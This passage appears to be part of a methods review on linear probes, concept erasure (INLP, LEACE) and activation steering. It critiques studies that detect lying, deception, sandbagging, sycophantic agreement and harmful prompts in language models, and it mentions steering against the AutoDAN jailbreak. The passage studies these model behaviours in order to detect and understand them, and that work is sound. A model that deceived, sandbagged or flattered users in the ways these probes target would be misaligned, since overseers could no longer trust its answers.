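Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. In the example, this correlation is 0.995.

Ying and colleagues used the covariance-weighted cosine to compare their probes for different kinds of truth and lying. For each pair of variants, they calculated the cosine between a probe trained on the first and a probe trained on the second, weighted by the second variant's covariance. A linear fit on these weighted cosines explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for plain cosines. Most plain cosines were near zero, even between definitions and empirical facts, where the transfer AUROC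 was 0.99. Near-zero plain cosines between trained probes are therefore weak evidence for separate representations. This weakens one argument made by Azizian and colleagues, whose plain cosines correlated with transfer at only 0.59.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) shows mathematically that the weighted cosine is close to a restatement of the transfer score. An R² of 0.98 therefore doesn't by itself show that the geometry of the probes explains why some transfer and others don't. Let s be the gap between the two classes in the first probe's scores on the second variant, measured in standard deviations. For balanced classes with normally distributed scores, the AUROC is again Φ(s/√2). If the second probe separates its own classes almost perfectly, its scores are practically the labels. The weighted cosine is then the correlation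 between the first probe's scores and the labels, which is s/√(4 + s²).

| Gap between classes, s | Transfer AUROC | Covariance-weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The weighted cosine and the transfer AUROC both depend only on s and level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. A model that represented every variant separately would give the same line, but with the points for pairs of different variants clustered around a cosine of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. A high weighted cosine therefore can't independently confirm a transfer result. Computing it also requires labelled examples of the second variant, which the experimenter could use to measure the AUROC directly.

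Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found R² values of at least 0.93 across three models, several layers and three groups of datasets, including ones about gender and sentiment. The value fell to 0.79 when they used differences of means, for which the proof doesn't hold. The weighted cosine is most useful for showing when a low plain cosine is misleading.

### Low cosines between correctness directions

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used plain cosines to argue that models have several representations of correctness. They studied five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (school science), the high-school biology part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. For each benchmark, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right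 answers, using up to 50 questions. No two directions in the same model had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were below 0.17. They concluded that models represent different kinds of correctness in independent subspaces.

The results for biology don't support this well. The researchers computed the biology direction from only 10 to 30 questions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing answers with this direction was no more accurate than choosing the model's most probable answer. The science direction beat that baseline by 20.4 percentage points on the same biology questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the gains were 7.7 points for the biology direction and 19.7 for the science direction. The biology direction was probably very noisy, so its low cosine with the science direction is weak evidence about the models.

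The evidence is better for TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA direction raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 41.5 points and the science direction raised it by 4.8, so the difference between the two directions affects detection. That difference could still come from the wording of the benchmark's correct answers, which a text-only floor would help to check.

Two precisely measured directions can share a part even when the cosine between them is low. Yoo and Skapars suggest that the components a deception probe relies on most encode surface features of its training data. If so, two probes could differ mainly in those components. Directions at right angles can also belong to one cone, as in the research on refusal.

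### Counting the dimensions of a set of directions

With many variants there are too many cosines to interpret one by one, since 55 variants make 1,485 pairs. *Singular value decomposition* summarises them all at once.

1. Scale each variant's direction to length 1 and write the directions as the rows of a matrix.
2. Find the axis that captures as much of the rows' total squared length as possible. Then find the best axis at right angles to it, and so on.
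3. Each axis has a singular value, σ, whose square is the amount of squared length captured. Divide each σ² by the total to get the axis's share.

The list of shares is called the *spectrum*. In this invented matrix, each of the three variants combines a shared direction with a component of its own, and the cosine between any two variants is 0.5.

| Variant | Shared | Addition A | Addition B | Addition C |
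|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| C | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The squared singular values are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the shares are 67%, 17% and 17%. The first axis has a cosine of 0.87 with the shared direction, rather than 1, because it also includes a little of each addition.

An *effective rank* reduces the spectrum to a single number and can be calculated in several ways. Counting the axes needed to reach a chosen share gives one axis for 60% here, two for 80% and three for 90%. The *participation ratio*, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, gives 2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses a third measure, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of axis i, which gives 2.4 here. All three equal 1 when every direction lies on one line.

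The choice of measure can matter even more in real data. *From Stories to Features* (2026) stacked directions for 1,036 concepts in Qwen3-8B and found a participation ratio of 10.3. Four axes captured 50% of the squared length and six captured 64%, but reaching 90% took 46. A paper that reported only one of these numbers could put the dimension count anywhere from four to 46.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

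Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) applied this method to harmful content in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They took 55 categories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, from an existing dataset, with ten prompts for each. For each category, they trained a linear probe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish the category's prompts from ten harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They then stacked the 55 probe directions and counted the axes needed to reach 95%. One axis was enough in every layer except the second-to-last.

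If the directions were equally long and equally far apart, a share of 95% would require an average cosine of about 0.95. This is remarkably close agreement for probes trained on so few prompts, so they must have detected a strong signal common to all the categories. That signal could be harmfulness or any other difference between the harmful dataset and the Alpaca instructions, because Alpaca supplied the harmless examples for every probe.

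Other results in the paper make the second explanation plausible. The probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on held-out examples from the same data, but only 0.65 on harmful prompts and mathematics problems from other datasets. In a separate collection of text, the probes for weapons (at layer 16) and data theft (at layer 19) shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "Talal", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". This fits a single direction that responds partly to the style of news reports. To separate the explanations, one could give each category harmless prompts on its own topic, such as questions about the history of weapons. If the directions still lay along one line, harmfulness would be a much more likely cause.

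Steering along the main axis cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%, so this direction affects behavior. But after the researchers removed each probe's direction, new probes could still identify the categories accurately, and the new directions also lay mostly along one axis. An effective rank of 1 therefore describes the first set of probes, while the activations contained at least one more direction that probes could use to identify the categories.

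### What changes the count

Suppose an experimenter adds variants to the invented matrix, each combining the shared direction with a new component of its own. The cosine between any two variants is still 0.5, but the other measures change.

| Number of variants | Share of first axis | Axes needed for 90% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 55% | 8 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 51% | 40 | 3.8 |

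Noise can produce the same table. If all 50 variants had the same direction, but each estimate came from 32 examples per class as in the earlier calculation, the cosines would again be about 0.5 and the 90% count would be about 40 instead of 1. Reusing a neutral set has the opposite effect and makes unrelated directions look related. For 50 unrelated directions, the first axis should have a share of 2%, but cosines of 0.25 from the reused set would raise it to 26.5%.

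The number of axes also depends on the list of variants. Three unrelated variants need three axes to reach 90%. If the experimenter adds seven near-copies of the first, such as seven kinds of online fraud, the shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, and two axes are enough. The count falls because one topic now dominates the list, even though the model hasn't changed. A shared topic can also create overlap between variants that differ in the behavior of interest, for example if two kinds of deception both appear only in conversations about finance.

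These problems make a bare count hard to interpret, so an experimenter should report the whole spectrum and how it changes as variants are added or removed. Shuffling labels within each variant gives a baseline spectrum that shows what noise and a reused neutral set can produce. It also helps to find the axes in one half of the data and check how much of the directions' squared length they capture in the other half, since axes that come from noise won't recur.

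### Counting the components a detector needs

Some studies instead count how many components of the activations a detector needs. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested whether deception in four Gemma 3 models forms a line, a subspace or a cone. According to a summary, the study reduced the activations to their top k principal components and trained a linear classifier on those. With one component, the AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.80, but with five or more the classifiers recovered the signal. The paper concludes that deception isn't a single linear direction.

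That conclusion doesn't follow from the component counts. A linear classifier that uses five components is still a weighted sum, so it scores examples along one direction. The experiment shows that this direction isn't the first principal component, which is unsurprising. In Ying and colleagues' data, true and false statements overlapped along the directions of greatest variation, even though probes separated them almost perfectly. The same objection applies to the paper's own results, since linear probes trained on full activations had AUROCs of at least 0.998.

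The paper has better evidence against a shared direction in its transfer tests, where probes failed to generalize between kinds of deception. It also reports that no subspace was statistically significant for any single kind of deception, and suggests that the signal consists of many features too weak to detect individually. But a failure to find a significant subspace doesn't show that none exists. Probes trained on several writing styles reached average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training, so one direction could detect deception across a range of styles.

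### One feature with many values

Even a reliable count of two or more dimensions doesn't establish that a concept has several representations. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, but this one represents a single feature with seven values. If the days were evenly spaced, the directions from the center to neighboring days would have a cosine of 0.62, and those to days three apart would have a cosine of −0.90. From these cosines alone, someone might conclude that the model represents some days similarly and others as opposites.

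Image models also represent some single concepts in several dimensions. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), the representation of an object's size followed a nearly straight path as the size changed, while the representation of its orientation followed a smooth curve in two dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) allowed each visual concept up to 16 dimensions and found that concepts used two to four on average. Concepts in language models may differ, but these results make it unsafe to assume that each dimension is a separate representation.

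A single feature for a behavior might vary by degree or by kind. Activations for lies, for example, could follow a curve from slight exaggeration to complete invention. Directions computed from the two ends would then differ even though the model used one feature for both. An experimenter can check this by collecting intermediate cases and seeing whether their activations fall along a path between the ends. The experimenter can also check which combinations of scores occur. If two dimensions belong to separate representations, some examples should score high on each one alone, some on both and some on neither. If they form a single circular feature, the examples should lie around a ring with an empty center. Counting dimensions can't distinguish these cases, because a ring and a filled disk both have an effective rank of 2.

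## Removing directions one after another

Angles and effective ranks describe directions that an experimenter has already found. The experimenter can search for more with a removal test, which involves finding a direction that detects the concept, deleting it from the activations, and training another probe on what is left. If the second probe also works, the model may have a second representation, but this result alone does not establish that.

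### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard procedure, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), to stop classifiers from using information such as gender.

1. Train a linear probe on labelled activations, and call its list of weights w.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w, giving x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations.
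4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.

Step 2 applies the earlier ablation formula to stored activations instead of a running model. In matrix form it is x′ = Px, with P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw), where I is the matrix that leaves an activation unchanged. The name comes from the probe's nullspace, the set of points with w·x = 0. After k rounds the experimenter has k directions at right angles to one another, because the data no longer vary along the directions already removed.

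Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues removed directions one after another from GloVe, a collection of fixed vectors for words. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated the 7,500 words most associated with men from the 7,500 most associated with women, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of removal. They concluded that the "gender subspace" needs "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". By the same reasoning, five successful rounds on deception data would mean five representations of deception.

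Two invented examples show why the number of rounds can be too high or too low. In both, an activation consists of two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average lie minus average honest answer | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Noise in the two numbers | correlation of 0.8 | independent |
| Best first probe | (1, −0.8) | (1, 1) |
| Its AUROC | above 0.999 | 0.98 |
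| Second probe, after removal | (0.8, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Its AUROC | 0.91 | 0.50 |

In Example 1, lying changes only the first number. The second number is useless alone, but it helps the probe because noise that raises the first number usually raises the second too. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first cancels much of that noise. INLP then removes the tilted direction (1, −0.8) instead of (4, 0), so the averages still differ by about (1.6, 2.0), and a second probe can detect that difference. Probes therefore succeed in two rounds even though the class averages differ along a single line.

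In Example 2, either number alone detects lies with an AUROC of 0.92, and different parts of a model could rely on different numbers. The best probe adds the two numbers. Removing that sum leaves only their difference, which is the same on average for lies and honest answers, so INLP stops after one round without showing that two separate numbers carry the information.

The type of probe also affects the count. A difference-of-means probe would remove the direction (4, 0) in Example 1 and stop after one round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed this single step, called *mean projection*, as a replacement for INLP. On the gender data, it kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the rest of the space less.

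*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) revised a conclusion about gender that some of the same researchers had drawn using INLP. It proved for linear regression that INLP does not generally find the smallest set of directions to remove. INLP starts by removing the best predictor of the label, which correlations in the data can tilt, as in Example 1. The direction that needs removing is the covariance between the activations and the label. For classification, the paper introduced R-LACE, which searches for the projection that makes the best probe perform as badly as possible. The table shows the paper's results for short biographies processed by BERT, an early language model.

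| Removal | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Removing one well-chosen dimension was therefore enough to stop a linear classifier from detecting gender, so INLP's 100 rounds are weak evidence of how many representations of gender BERT has.

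### Why one dimension is always enough for two classes

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains this result with a theorem. No linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The theorem covers all convex losses, including those usually used to train linear probes.

If lies and honest answers have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. A linear probe's average score on a class equals its score on that class's average activation, so both classes have the same average score. Replacing each example's score with its class average never raises a convex loss, and here it gives every example the same score, as a constant guess would.

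Equal averages are also necessary. If the averages differ, an experimenter can start from the best constant guess and add a small weight along the difference. The benefit grows in proportion to the weight, while the error from the added noise grows with the square of the weight, so a small enough weight always lowers the loss.

Two classes have two averages, and one vector, δ, separates them. Removing one dimension is therefore enough. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. For two classes its formula reduces to

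x′ = x − δ × (u·(x − μ)) / (u·δ), with u = Σ⁻¹δ

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix. In Example 1, LEACE replaces the first number with the best prediction of it from the second. With equally many lies and honest answers, the mean squared change is 4.36, compared with 5 for setting the first number to its average.

Erasing a label with k classes requires removing at most k − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues had to remove 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT. INLP had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

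LEACE is better for removal, but it can't show how many representations the model has either. For a two-valued label, it removes one dimension whether the model has one representation of the concept or ten. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained afterwards on the same data will also fail by construction. They add that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score. For example, if three lies score 1, 1 and −2 and three honest answers all score 0, both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 2/3.

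### What INLP removes besides the concept

Even a perfect detector can point in a direction that mixes the concept with something else. Suppose two numbers represent each answer, the first for lying and the second for topic. The lies are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the honest answers are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first number alone separates them, with the closest points a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe along (1, 1) increases that distance to 1.41, because topic matches the label in the two points that were closest. A probe trained to maximise the distance will therefore point along (1, 1), and removing that direction deletes part of the topic information while leaving part of the information about lying.

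In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that, under general conditions, a probe uses features other than the concept's own, even when the concept's features alone allow perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then mixes the two kinds of features. Later rounds can't undo this mixing, and enough rounds can erase the whole representation. In tests on four datasets, INLP removed more of the features needed for the main task as the task became more strongly correlated with the concept, and the main classifier eventually did no better than chance.

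This matters when experimenters remove a concept to find out whether a model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove concepts from BERT and measured how much worse it predicted words after each removal. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the test for parts of speech, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. The INLP result could come from removing hundreds of dimensions rather than from removing the parts of speech.

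### Removing one variant and testing another

One way to test whether two variants share a representation is to remove the information about variant A and measure what happens to variant B. If the model represents both in the same way, removing A's direction should make B undetectable too. If their directions are unrelated, B should be unaffected. Counting rounds on a single dataset can't distinguish these cases.

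Between these extremes, the result depends on the cosine c between the two differences of means. With equal, independent noise, a fraction √(1 − c²) of the gap between B's classes remains. The table gives the AUROC of a new probe for B when the original gap is 6 standard deviations.

| Cosine between A and B | Share of B's gap left | AUROC for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 87% | above 0.999 |
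| 0.9 | 44% | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 |

A new probe can therefore be almost perfect on B even if the two directions nearly coincide. AUROC hardly changes while the gap is large, so an experimenter should also report the gap in standard deviations before and after the removal.

B can also remain detectable after A's direction is removed without having a component of its own. In the earlier example, the differences are (3, 4) for ordinary lies, which contain only the shared part, and (7, 1) for lies told to please. With a standard deviation of 2, removing (7, 1) still leaves ordinary lies detectable with an AUROC of 0.89, because the shared direction lies only partly along the removed one. The experimenter can conclude only that the two differences are not parallel.

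Removing a direction computed from both variants together can also be misleading, because the concept may still be detectable within each variant. In the earlier example with differences of (3, 3) and (3, −3), the pooled difference is (3, 0) if both variants have equally many examples. LEACE removes it, and no pooled probe works afterward. But a difference of (0, 3) remains in one variant and (0, −3) in the other, so a separate probe for each would have an AUROC of 0.98 if the standard deviation is 1.

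He and colleagues proved the general version for data with two groups. If the label has a direction in each group and the two are not parallel, a linear classifier can still predict the label in at least one group after LEACE is applied to the pooled data. In chest X-rays, for example, after they removed information about whether a patient had a chest tube, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their remedy is to remove the label's direction in each group, which removes up to two dimensions. For several variants of lying, an experimenter could likewise remove one direction per variant.

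Because pooled removal can fail in this way, it can also test whether the variants share a direction. If removing the pooled direction leaves every variant undetectable on its own, their differences of means lie along the same line. If some variants remain detectable, their directions differ, and the size of the remaining gap shows by how much.

### General and specific directions for truth

Ying and colleagues combined pooled and separate removal in a procedure they call *stratified INLP*. They applied it to their five types of truth, the two kinds of lying, and three existing tests of deception (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging).

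1. Train a probe on all ten datasets together, remove its direction, and repeat, for five directions in total.
2. Do the same for smaller groups, such as definitions, empirical facts and fiction.
3. Train a probe on each dataset separately, remove its direction, and repeat, for four directions per dataset.

The first direction shared by all datasets had accuracies from 0.85 (on logical claims) to 1.00 (on insider trading). The next four were also accurate on every dataset. The final directions were accurate on their own dataset, but most were near chance on the others. The numbers in the paper's main text add up to 14 shared directions removed before that stage, but a heading in the appendix gives 21.

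Ying and colleagues take these results as evidence that general and specific directions coexist. The general directions could still be superpositions of unrelated specific ones, but the success of later rounds seems to count against this. In the earlier example, where each of five variants raises a different number, the first pooled probe gives the five numbers equal weight. The weights of any second probe at right angles to it must add up to zero across those numbers, so if it ranks lies above honest answers in some variants, it must rank them below in others. Repeated success on every variant would therefore require either a shared direction or several directions for each variant.

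That argument assumes that the first probe is an exact sum of the variants' directions, which correlated noise can prevent. Suppose each of the five numbers has a noisy partner, as in Example 1, and lying in each variant raises that variant's number by 4. On every variant, the first pooled probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and the second has 0.72, although the variants still share no direction. If lying raised the same number in all five variants instead, the second probe's AUROC would be 0.91.

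High accuracy over five rounds is therefore some evidence of sharing or redundancy, but unrelated directions could also produce it if the signal is strong enough. A better test would exclude the same dataset from training in every round, then score the probes on it. In the example with unrelated directions, the first and second probes would both score 0.5 on the excluded variant. Ying and colleagues included all ten datasets in the training data for their five general directions.

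Specific directions can appear even when a concept doesn't have several distinct representations. The pooled rounds remove most of what works in every dataset, so a direction found afterward in one dataset is unlikely to transfer to the others. It could come from slightly different versions of one representation, or from wording peculiar to that dataset. A text-only floor for each dataset would help to rule out the wording explanation.

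In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time, then retrained probes on each dataset and tested them on all the others. Detection of the erased type fell to about 0.5, while new probes for the other types remained almost perfect on their own data. Some of these probes still transferred well to certain datasets but failed completely on others. This is the most informative result because it suggests that some pairs of datasets share a direction that others lack.

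The near-perfect scores of the other probes are weaker evidence. A true-or-false label has two values, so each erasure deleted only one dimension. The other types of truth would still be detectable after that, even if their directions had cosines of 0.9 with the erased one.

The same problem affects Ying and colleagues' estimate of how many datasets share each direction. The estimate assigns most of the shared structure to groups of three to six datasets, but it assumes that erasing a dataset deletes every direction that the dataset shares with others. In the example with (3, 4) and (7, 1), the shared direction partly survived. The calculation also adds up AUROCs as if each shared direction contributed a fixed amount, although AUROC levels off near 1. The estimate is best treated as a hypothesis about which datasets overlap.

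### When to stop, and what to compare with

Before starting INLP, an experimenter should fix the type of probe, its settings and a stopping rule. One reasonable rule is to stop when the AUROC on held-out examples falls within the range that shuffled labels produce. A useless probe will occasionally score above that range by chance, so the rule could require two consecutive rounds within it. The scores from every round are more informative than the number of rounds, since three rounds could produce scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 or of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.56.

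Testing on the examples used to fit the removal can make the remaining signal look too weak. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, found that cross-validated accuracy then falls below chance. After mean projection, lies and honest answers have the same average. Leaving out one lie for testing shifts the average of the other lies slightly away from it, so it is closer to the honest average. Johansson proved that a classifier that picks the nearer average can at best tie on the left-out example. The effect appears even when the labels are unrelated to the data, so an AUROC below 0.5 after removal doesn't mean that the model has a reversed representation. Fitting the removal on separate examples avoids the problem.

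A removal fitted on limited data misses part of the true direction, which causes the opposite problem on new examples. The table shows what remains in new data after removing the estimated difference of means, for the earlier calculation with 4,096 independent numbers and a gap of 16 standard deviations.

| Examples per class used for the removal | Remaining gap, in standard deviations | AUROC of the best new probe |
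|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.3 | above 0.999 |
| 320 | 4.8 | above 0.999 |
| 3,200 | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| 32,000 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The data here contain only one direction, but in every row a probe trained on enough new data would appear to find a second. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, which reduces the error. With 200 dimensions and 320 examples per class, the AUROC would be 0.79. He et al. found the same dependence for LEACE. When the signal is strong, the remaining squared gap grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

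An experimenter can measure this error by removing variant A's direction, estimated from half of A's examples, and then training and testing a new probe on the other half. Suppose the two variants were equally easy to detect before the removal, and the new probe for A scores 0.80 after it. If a new probe for B also scores 0.80 after the same removal, the result gives no reason to think that the variants' directions differ. If the probe for B scores 0.99, the directions probably differ.

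Experiments that measure a model's behavior after a removal also need a control, because deleting any part of the activations can harm the model's performance. The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. This raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also equalises the class averages raised the loss to 3.24, so the size of the effect depends partly on the erasure method, even when removing random directions has no effect.

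INLP sometimes fails this control. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing random directions harmed the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE.

Random directions can also be too easy a control, since most of them carry little of the variance in real activations. Elazar and colleagues used a harder control by removing directions that INLP had learned from shuffled labels. BERT's word predictions still became significantly worse, though more slowly than with the real labels. Another control removes random directions that carry as much variance as the concept's direction.

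If a signal remains after these checks, the label is linearly readable outside the removed direction. The signal could come from another representation of the concept, from part of the original representation that the removal missed, or from a cue such as wording. Comparing it with the text-only floor helps assess the last possibility. Probing can't show whether the model uses the signal.

Finding no remaining signal is also limited evidence, because INLP and LEACE only protect against linear probes. In the GloVe experiment, a small neural network could still identify gender with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, found a similar gap in BERT after using R-LACE to remove gender bias. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%. But words with a strong gender bias still had similarly biased words as their nearest neighbors,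 and the correlation between a word's bias and that of its neighbors fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

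## Intervening on one behavior and measuring the others

A probe can detect a signal that has no effect on the model's output, so to find out whether the model uses a direction, an experimenter has to change the activations along it while the model runs. Measuring several behaviors after each change can also show whether they respond to the same directions.

### Building a cross-effect table

1. Compute a direction for each behavior and scale all of them to the same length.
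2. Choose the layer by steering on a separate set of prompts.
3. Steer along each direction, or ablate it, and measure every behavior on new prompts.
4. Do the same with at least 20 random directions of equal length. Directions computed from shuffled labels are a harder control.
5. Repeat at several strengths, both adding and subtracting the direction.
6. Check that the replies still make sense and that the model can still do an unrelated task.

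Step 2 matters because the best layer for detection is often a poor one for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that probes in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B were most accurate at layer 27, the last layer. Steering worked best in the middle-to-late layers and had almost no effect at either end of the network.

The results go into a *cross-effect table*, with a row for each direction and a column for each behavior. Here is an invented one for two variants of lowballing.

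| Direction added | Low answers, Plain | Low answers, Wish | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 99% |
| Plain | 60% | 24% | 98% |
| Wish | 13% | 65% | 97% |
| Random (average of 50) | 12% | 23% | 98% |

The Plain direction raises low answers by 50 percentage points in Plain and by 4 in Wish. Random directions raise them by 3 points in Wish, so the 4-point rise probably just comes from disturbing the model.

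A table of results at a single intervention strength can be misleading. Suppose one internal quantity drives two behaviors, but behavior B needs more of it than behavior A. If s is the amount added and the noise is normally distributed, the rates might be Φ(s − 1) for A and Φ(s − 3) for B.

| Amount added | Behavior A | Behavior B | Change in A ÷ change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.1% | – |
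| 1 | 50% | 2% | 16 |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 84% | 1.0 |

Weak steering appears to affect A almost exclusively, although both behaviors depend on the same quantity.

Very strong steering can also reduce a model's output to repetition. When Galeone and colleagues steered too hard, Gemma repeated "Paris" and Llama repeated "Tok". Such text contains no lies, so an experimenter who counted only lies would record a success. Two measures of the same steering can also disagree. For sycophancy, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strength at which an automatic readout of the steering effect turned negative while a judge's rating of the replies was at its highest.

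### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues distinguished three behaviors: sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and exaggerated praise of the user. In a typical prompt, the user says "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks. The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and independently varied whether the claim was true and whether the reply contained praise.

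They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples when no user opinion was given, so that ignorance couldn't explain its agreement with a wrong opinion. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech so that calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be excessive. They also included neutral remarks in some replies, such as "That's a passable question", so that a direction for praise couldn't just detect any comment on the user.

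Each behavior's direction is the difference of means between examples of that behavior and all other examples. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, while the direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both. Similarly, in Llama-3.3-70B, the share of sycophantic agreements that the directions misclassified as genuine fell from 42% in the early layers to 7% in the late layers.

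The researchers then added each direction at one layer at a time and measured all three behaviors. They summarised the results with a *selectivity ratio*:

selectivity = change in the target behavior / largest change in another behavior

The denominator is never less than one percentage point, so tiny cross-effects can't produce very large ratios. A layer counted as selective if the target changed by at least 3 points and the ratio was at least 3. The table gives average changes across layers, in percentage points.

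| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest other change | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

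Steering was mostly selective, and results for a smaller Qwen model were similar. Praise in the Llama model is a partial exception, because its cross-effect of 7.89 points is larger than the effect that either agreement direction had on its own target. The directions kept their original lengths, so the praise direction may have steered the model more strongly. Praise is also hard to compare with agreement, because the researchers measured it by making the model complete "you are ..." and having a classifier rate the adjective from −1 to 1.

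They also removed each behavior's directions from the activations and tested which behaviors could still be detected. Removing a behavior's own directions reduced its AUROC to about chance, while the other behaviors usually remained detectable. In the early layers, however, removing the directions for genuine agreement made sycophantic agreement harder to detect. As the previous section explained, being able to detect a behavior after the removal is only weak evidence that its representation is separate. They also removed the other two behaviors' directions before steering, and the effects remained selective.

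Earlier researchers successfully steered "sycophancy" as a whole, but this result is compatible with either one representation or several. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a difference of means computed from examples of several behaviors overlaps with the direction for each behavior. For example, the average of two perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so adding it strengthens both.

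### Tests on outside benchmarks

The steering tests on arithmetic and simple facts have a weakness, because a single direction for agreeing with the user would have produced the same selective pattern. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers tried to increase sycophantic agreement and reduce genuine agreement. Adding the single direction would raise sycophantic agreement but could hardly raise genuine agreement, which was already near its maximum. Subtracting it would lower genuine agreement but could hardly lower sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero.

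A harder test used 2,451 examples based on TruthfulQA, in which users suggest, for example, that there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of cases and with true claims in 6.2%, which left more room for change. Steering at layer 46 of Qwen3-30B had these effects, in percentage points:

| Intervention | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
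|---|---|---|
| Add the sycophantic direction | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Subtract the sycophantic direction | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Add the genuine direction | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Subtract the genuine direction | −0.2 | −0.9 |

These effects are much smaller, but they are better evidence against a single agreement direction. Such a direction should raise both kinds of agreement in similar proportions, however it was computed. Testing random directions would help show how much of a 3-point change comes from simply disturbing the model. The reported selectivity ratios of 4.5 and 2.9 add no information to the table, because every relevant cross-effect was below one point, so the denominator was 1.

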